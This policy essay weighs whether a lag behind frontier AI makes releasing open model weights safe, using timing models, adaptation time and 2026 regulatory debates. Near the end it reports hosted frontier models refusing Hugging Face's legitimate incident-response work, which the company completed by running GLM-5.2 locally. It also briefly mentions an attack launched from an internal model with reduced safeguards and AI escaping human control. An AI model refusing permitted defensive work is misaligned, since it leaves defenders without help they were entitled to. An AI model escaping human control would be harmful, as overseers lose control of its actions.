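Open models nearly caught up with closed ones in 2024. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* cites Mozilla's July 2026 estimates that closed models led by about 8 percentage points in January 2024 and half a point that August. The lead was close to zero by February 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, but then grew to 3.3 points as closed reasoning models improved.

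Even the speed of that catch-up depends on the test. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. Llama 3.1 405B was the first to do so, yet on Raschka's index it was only 71 days behind when it came out.

The evidence since early 2025 is mixed on whether open models' lag is shrinking. Epoch's overall estimate rose from three months to four, while AISI's range for cyberattacks fell. On Raschka's index, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Judging by those three, the lag seems to be shrinking, but Llama was 71 days behind in 2024, less than DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi K3.

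Mozilla's figures imply the fastest convergence. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That is a lot to conclude from a calculation Mozilla calls simplified. Open developers may also find it harder to overtake closed models than to follow them, particularly if they rely on distillation.

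The estimates since early 2025 fit a roughly steady lag better than a shrinking or growing one, though cyberattacks may be an exception. Even with a steady lag, the difference in ability can grow. If closed models can always handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, open models will manage tasks of about 1.1 hours when closed ones manage two hours, and about seven hours when closed ones manage twelve.

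## Whether a lag makes release safe

A developer that opens an older or weaker model can make the relative argument that the release changes little because people can already download something about as good. It can also make the absolute argument that the model could not do serious harm in anyone's hands, whatever else is available. The relative argument becomes easier to make as open models catch up with closed ones, while the absolute argument becomes harder because the models that companies publish keep improving.

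To support the relative argument, a company has to compare its model with others that an attacker could download. To support the absolute argument, it has to find out what the model can do after hostile retraining, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. A year's lag behind the frontier establishes neither argument, because the model may still be well ahead of every other open model, and last year's frontier may already have been dangerous.

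### What a delay changes

Suppose a company always publishes its flagship's weights twelve months after launch. If the flagship of March 2027 can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, anyone can download that ability in March 2028. The same happens if the company instead opens a smaller model that stays a year behind the flagship. In both cases, the open model crosses every capability threshold a year after the flagship does. To keep its open models below a threshold for good, the company would have to stop publishing stronger ones at some point, which a fixed delay doesn't require.

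Something like this may already have happened in biology. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 fifteen months after OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent its precautionary High rating. Meta had given the original Muse Spark a similar rating. The comparison is rough because the companies define their levels differently and Meta did not rate the open version without safeguards in its announcement.

A delay can still reduce harm if people use it to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability without limiting the capability or its spread. Hospitals can replace vulnerable computers, for example, and companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests. The adaptation time is how long such work takes after the capability first appears. A twelve-month delay is long enough if society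 can prepare in ten months, but not if preparation takes three years.

### A simple model of the timing

The following model is this text's own. Suppose the strongest model in the world gains some dangerous ability in month 0. Four lengths of time, all in months, then matter:

- G is how far the best rival open model trails the frontier.
- b is how far the developer's own best model trails the frontier.
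- L is how long the developer waits before publishing that model's weights.
- A is the adaptation time.

The developer publishes the ability in month b + L. Its release brings the ability into the open

max(0, G − b − L)

months earlier than its rivals would have, and it precedes adequate defences by

max(0, A − b − L)

months. The "max" means that a negative result counts as zero. The relative argument succeeds when the first expression is zero. When the second is zero, the developer can make an absolute argument of a modest kind, that society can now cope with what the model does.

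This example assumes G = 4, which is close to current estimates, b = 0, for a developer at the frontier, and A = 12, which is only illustrative. A delay of 2.3 months is about what Meta chose for Muse Spark 1.2.

| Release delay (L) | Months ahead of rival open models | Months ahead of adequate defences |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 1.7 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose open models catch up and G falls to 2. The relative argument then requires a delay of only two months, so a delay of 2.3 months is enough, but the defences still need twelve months. A release that failed the relative test now passes it, although neither the released model nor the defences have changed.

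The time by which a developer already trails the frontier counts towards both delays. If open rivals trail the frontier by four months, a developer that trails by five can publish its model on launch day without getting ahead of them, but it would still be publishing seven months before the defences were ready.

In the model, a developer might also see little point in waiting for the defences. With G = 4, a rival makes the ability publicly available in month 4, so a company that waits until month 12 does not prevent the eight months of exposure in between. Publishing after 2.3 months adds only 1.7 months to that exposure. This is a fair argument for publishing early, but G depends on when other companies publish, and they may be reasoning the same way about this company.

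The model simplifies by treating an ability as either present or absent, and by assuming that defenders start work in month 0 and eventually succeed. If nobody notices the danger until month 3, the defences arrive in month 15. It also omits the benefits of openness, including any help that defenders get from the released AI model.

### Small steps and moving baselines

Kapoor and colleagues make a weaker claim for the relative argument than some developers do. They warn that their six-step assessment is not enough for deciding whether to release a model. It does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of release or the downsides of withholding it, and it covers only dangers that people have already thought of.

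In early 2024 they examined two kinds of misuse in detail. They judged that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws, where attackers already had good tools, but considerable risk in fake sexual images of real people, because users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a phone. Their judgement about software assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. That assumption looks weaker when attackers can privately run a model only a few months behind the frontier.

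Small increases can add up, as Bengio and colleagues warned. A rule that compares each new model with the best open one permits this, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If the rule lets each release gain three attack tasks in a hundred, twelve releases in a year could add 36 without breaking it. The total would be visible only to someone who kept comparing new models with the one available at the start.

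Release dates can move earlier in the same way. If one company publishes a month before its rivals would have, G falls from 4 to 3 for the next company. That company can publish a month earlier still and claim an equally small effect.

OpenAI's baseline for gpt-oss changed during its study, and once OpenAI had released gpt-oss, the next developer could include it in the baseline too.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest AI models already available. It found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they used. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the second baseline, which moves as new models are released, a potential slippery slope. Some widely available models already lack sufficient safeguards,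 so a new model can always look acceptable compared with the worst of them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that moving baselines may lead to "risk creep", but notes that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while less careful competitors carry on. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), if companies also counted the models they expect competitors to release in the baseline, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

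Even a company that only matches its competitors may add to the total harm. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* points out that accidents, such as a model giving bad health advice, probably increase with the number of users. A release by Google or Meta may reach millions of people who would never have sought out an equivalent model from a little-known lab. A developer could partly address this by reporting how its model compares with both the best open model and a model from a fixed date, and by setting a limit on the second comparison.

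### Faster progress and the same twelve months

When progress speeds up, a twelve-month-old model looks weaker beside the flagship. If task length doubles every 5.5 months, as Mozilla estimates for closed models, and the flagship can complete eight-hour tasks, its predecessor from twelve months earlier can complete tasks of about 1.8 hours. If the doubling time fell to three months, the predecessor could complete only half-hour tasks. A company could cite the wider gap as a sign that its open model had become safer.

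But if models become dangerous once they can do eight-hour tasks, the company still releases a model that can do them twelve months after its flagship first could, so defenders get no extra time. They probably need more, because the length of task that frontier models can do doubles four times in those twelve months instead of about twice, and several new dangers may emerge at once.

AI could also help defenders work faster. Companies can use a frontier model to find the flaws that next year's open models will be able to exploit. This would shorten the time needed to adapt some kinds of software, but much of the work, such as testing a fix on hospital equipment or training staff, depends on people and budgets.

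### Using the time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a dangerous ability appearing in frontier models and spreading widely an "adaptation buffer". She was replying to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now of Meta, to prevent dangerous models from spreading by tracking chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards.

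Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability. A government can track who is closest to building the most powerful AI by watching the few developers with enormous computing clusters. But to stop novices from engineering smallpox, it has to control a particular ability, and the cost of reproducing any given ability falls quickly. Toner observes that an ability often goes from needing a world-class cluster to needing only a gaming chip within a couple of years. Controls on that ability would then have to cover more and more people while achieving less.

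She compares this with a world in which a bomb needed less uranium every year, until the traces in a large plot of land were enough. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* also uses the nuclear comparison. Controls on nuclear weapons have required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although inspectors can track a physical material, enriched uranium.

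Toner still thinks it is valuable for companies to keep new frontier models private, with open equivalents following months or years later, because people can use the time to prepare. Governments could screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and help power grid operators prepare for new kinds of attack. They could also forecast dangerous abilities before they appear, which would let defenders start earlier. In the timing model above, if defenders start six months before month 0, a twelve-month programme is ready in month 6. That is two months after rival open models arrive in month 4, instead of eight.

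Toner admits that this may not be enough if AI advances very fast or if critical infrastructure proves too hard to overhaul. She also mentions that somebody could discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, a danger no release delay would prevent. She limits the argument to misuse by people because she is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

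### Who has to wait

A delay holds some people back more than others. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a foreign intelligence service might steal a closed model's weights, distil the model or buy access through an intermediary. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program can't easily do any of these, so keeping the model closed may delay the volunteer longer than the intelligence service.

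Commey builds a mathematical model in which each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant average rate, λ, per year. The chance that a group has found one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Immediate release raises that chance to 100%, so the capability it adds is

q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the capability is to the group. In Commey's illustrative starting values, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year without a release, the attackers have a 61% chance of having found a substitute and the defenders 50%. If both find the capability equally useful, immediate release adds 39 points for the attackers and 50 for the defenders. Unskilled attackers have almost no other route to the capability, so they gain nearly all of it from the release.

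Companies can also give selected defenders early access before they publish the weights. Commey calculates the chance that one of these defenders has protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, μ is the rate at which the chosen defenders put protection in place, and τ is the length of the early-access period in years. Commey's starting value for μ is 2.5, so a defender takes about five months on average. At that rate, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time and a ten-week head start about 35%. If defenders take two years on average and attackers find a substitute in three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time, and making it longer hardly helps.

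Each of Commey's four policies is best under some conditions. Across 2,048 combinations of values, publishing with safeguards did best in 44%, early access for defenders in 31%, hosting alone in 18% and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. Hosting alone did best in 8% of cases when the ranges were narrow and 32% when they were wide. Commey acknowledges that nobody has measured how quickly attackers or defenders find substitutes.

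The model also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, which rules out shocks that affect both. A rival's open release is such a shock, because it offers everyone the same model on the same day. Some people still can't run such a model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for Kimi K3, more than a small hospital or criminal gang is likely to own. Commey's practical advice still applies without the exact figures: a company that says it is buying time should specify who is waiting, how else they could get the capability, and what defenders will have finished by the release date.

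### Lighter checks for models behind the frontier

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 combines relative and absolute standards. Tse and colleagues recommend that the checks on an open model depend on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them would need the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that equals them would need standardised tests, and one well below them would need only simplified evaluation and self-governance by its developers.

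Exempting models that trail the frontier from intensive checks spares the makers of weak models a lot of unnecessary work, but the exemption covers more capable models as the frontier advances. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model 15 points behind the frontier in late 2027 will be about as capable as the best closed model of late 2026. If models that capable needed intensive checks in 2026, the arrival of stronger ones by 2027 would not by itself make those checks unnecessary.

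Other parts of the framework reduce this problem. Tse and colleagues set "red lines" for dangers such as biological threats and cyberattacks, and would suspend any release that crossed one. They would set the thresholds lower for open models than for hosted ones, since anyone can modify an open model and no one can withdraw it. They also consider how well society could withstand the harm, so a model too dangerous to publish one year might be acceptable later. This nearly makes release depend on adaptation time, though they leave the decision to an overall judgement instead of a specific test. They also want developers to check periodically whether small increases have added up to a large one.

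In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) favour open weights for models whose abilities the developer has deliberately limited, such as those for teaching, but would not let the public download the most capable models at all. An independent body would assign each model to one of three tiers. Meeting any one criterion for the top tier, such as the ability to act without supervision, would be enough to place a model there.

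Even this proposal is partly relative, because Toh and Jain describe the top tier as models "at or near the frontier". They want the boundary to depend mostly on tests for dangerous abilities. If regulators relied on the description instead, a restricted model would move into a more open tier once better models appeared.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

American technology companies argued for openness on other grounds in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports 235 signatories and interprets the letter as an attempt to discourage the US government from limiting open models. Google, Meta, Mistral and SpaceX signed it, and OpenAI signed later, but Anthropic did not.

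The signatories accept that open models carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose a ban. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that more people can find and fix weaknesses in a model they can examine. They also warn that relying on a few closed models would mean that a single failure could affect everybody.

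These arguments do not depend on how far a model trails the frontier or on what it can do. The signatories name no ability that would make publication unwise, so their reasoning would apply to a very dangerous model as much as to Gemma. Signing also required little of Google and OpenAI, which can ask governments to avoid premature restrictions while keeping their own flagships closed.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied a few days later that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open models, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also thought it pointless to stop American businesses from using Chinese open models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. He wants mandatory testing before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks. The requirement would cover all sufficiently capable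 models, open or closed, from any country, and exempt weaker ones such as those from start-ups and universities.

Amodei's proposal uses an absolute standard, because test results would depend on what a model can do and not on how many similar ones exist. It would also address a weakness of voluntary policies that Özcan and colleagues identified in 2025, which is that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. But Amodei does not define "sufficiently capable". If regulators choose a fixed level, more small models will exceed it every year and the exemption will cover fewer developers. If they define it relative to the frontier, they will eventually exempt models as strong as those they once tested. Amodei adds that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's agreement.

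Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would benefit commercially if tests kept a strong open competitor off the market. Amodei denies that he aims to protect the business, and the tests would apply to Claude as well. Closed models would still have an advantage, because their developers can add monitoring on the server if the model alone looks too risky.

Amodei also wants stricter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. If these measures worked, they would increase G. Dangerous abilities would take longer to reach the public, and a company relying on the relative argument would have to wait longer before publishing its own model.

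### Testing the claim about defenders

An open model helped Hugging Face, as a defender, respond to the July 2026 attack. Commey recounts that the company used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions and work out which passwords and keys had been exposed. Hosted frontier models refused the work, so the company finished it with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence from reaching any outside provider. Hugging Face did not name the models that refused, but CBS News reports that they included Claude Opus and Fable.

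GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by several months but was still good enough for Hugging Face's job, where permission to work with attack code mattered more than the latest abilities. The example therefore supports releasing older models as well as new ones. It also suggests that an older model may be good enough for attackers, who would benefit from the same private access that helped Hugging Face.

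The case does not show that the weights had to be public. Commey suggests that a provider could offer an emergency mode for identified incident responders, or that an organisation could keep an approved model on its own servers without anyone publishing it. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a self-hosted model ready for work the hosted models refuse. Nobody compared GLM-5.2 with other models on the same evidence, so its contribution is hard to measure. The attack came from an internal OpenAI model with reduced safeguards, which supports the signatories' point that closed models are not safe merely because they are closed.

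In biology, however, a lag may be too short for defences to catch up. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while the defence would take years even in the best case. A health agency with the same model as the attacker would still have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. If adequate defences take 36 months from the arrival of the frontier model, an open release at 12 months precedes them by 24 months.

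Amodei says that rigorous testing before release should settle such questions. Tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker but not how long it would take to vaccinate a country, and a regulator would need evidence about both to judge whether a delay was long enough. Different dangers would probably also need different delays. A general model's biological and software abilities are in the same weights, so its release would have to wait for the longest delay.

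### Open models and US government testing

The US government was expanding its tests of closed models in 2026. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In August the White House showed companies a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models for 30 days before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and explicitly avoids restricting open models after their release.

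The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Chinese open models are outside the framework too. The government can still examine open models once they are public, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The results can help defenders prepare, but they come too late to influence the decision to publish.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exemption on the grounds that open and closed models have different life cycles and relationships with the government, so treating them identically would create paperwork without equal protection. Identical treatment would be difficult in practice, since an American official cannot make a Chinese laboratory submit its model. But the difference in life cycles is also a reason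 to test open models earlier, because if officials find a problem after launch, the developer can restrict a closed model but not an open one.

The exemption makes more sense if open models add little to what is already available. Most would not meet the "state-of-the-art" condition anyway while they trail the frontier by several months. The framework reportedly does not define that phrase. The exemption is harder to justify for open models that reach the frontier or gain a dangerous ability before defences exist, but it covers these too.

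Some companies sell a model first and publish its weights later, as Meta did with Muse Spark 1.2. A similar model might qualify for review before its hosted launch, when the company can still monitor users, and then need no further review before the company publishes the weights. The White House does not plan to publish its review framework, so outsiders can't check how it treats such a model.
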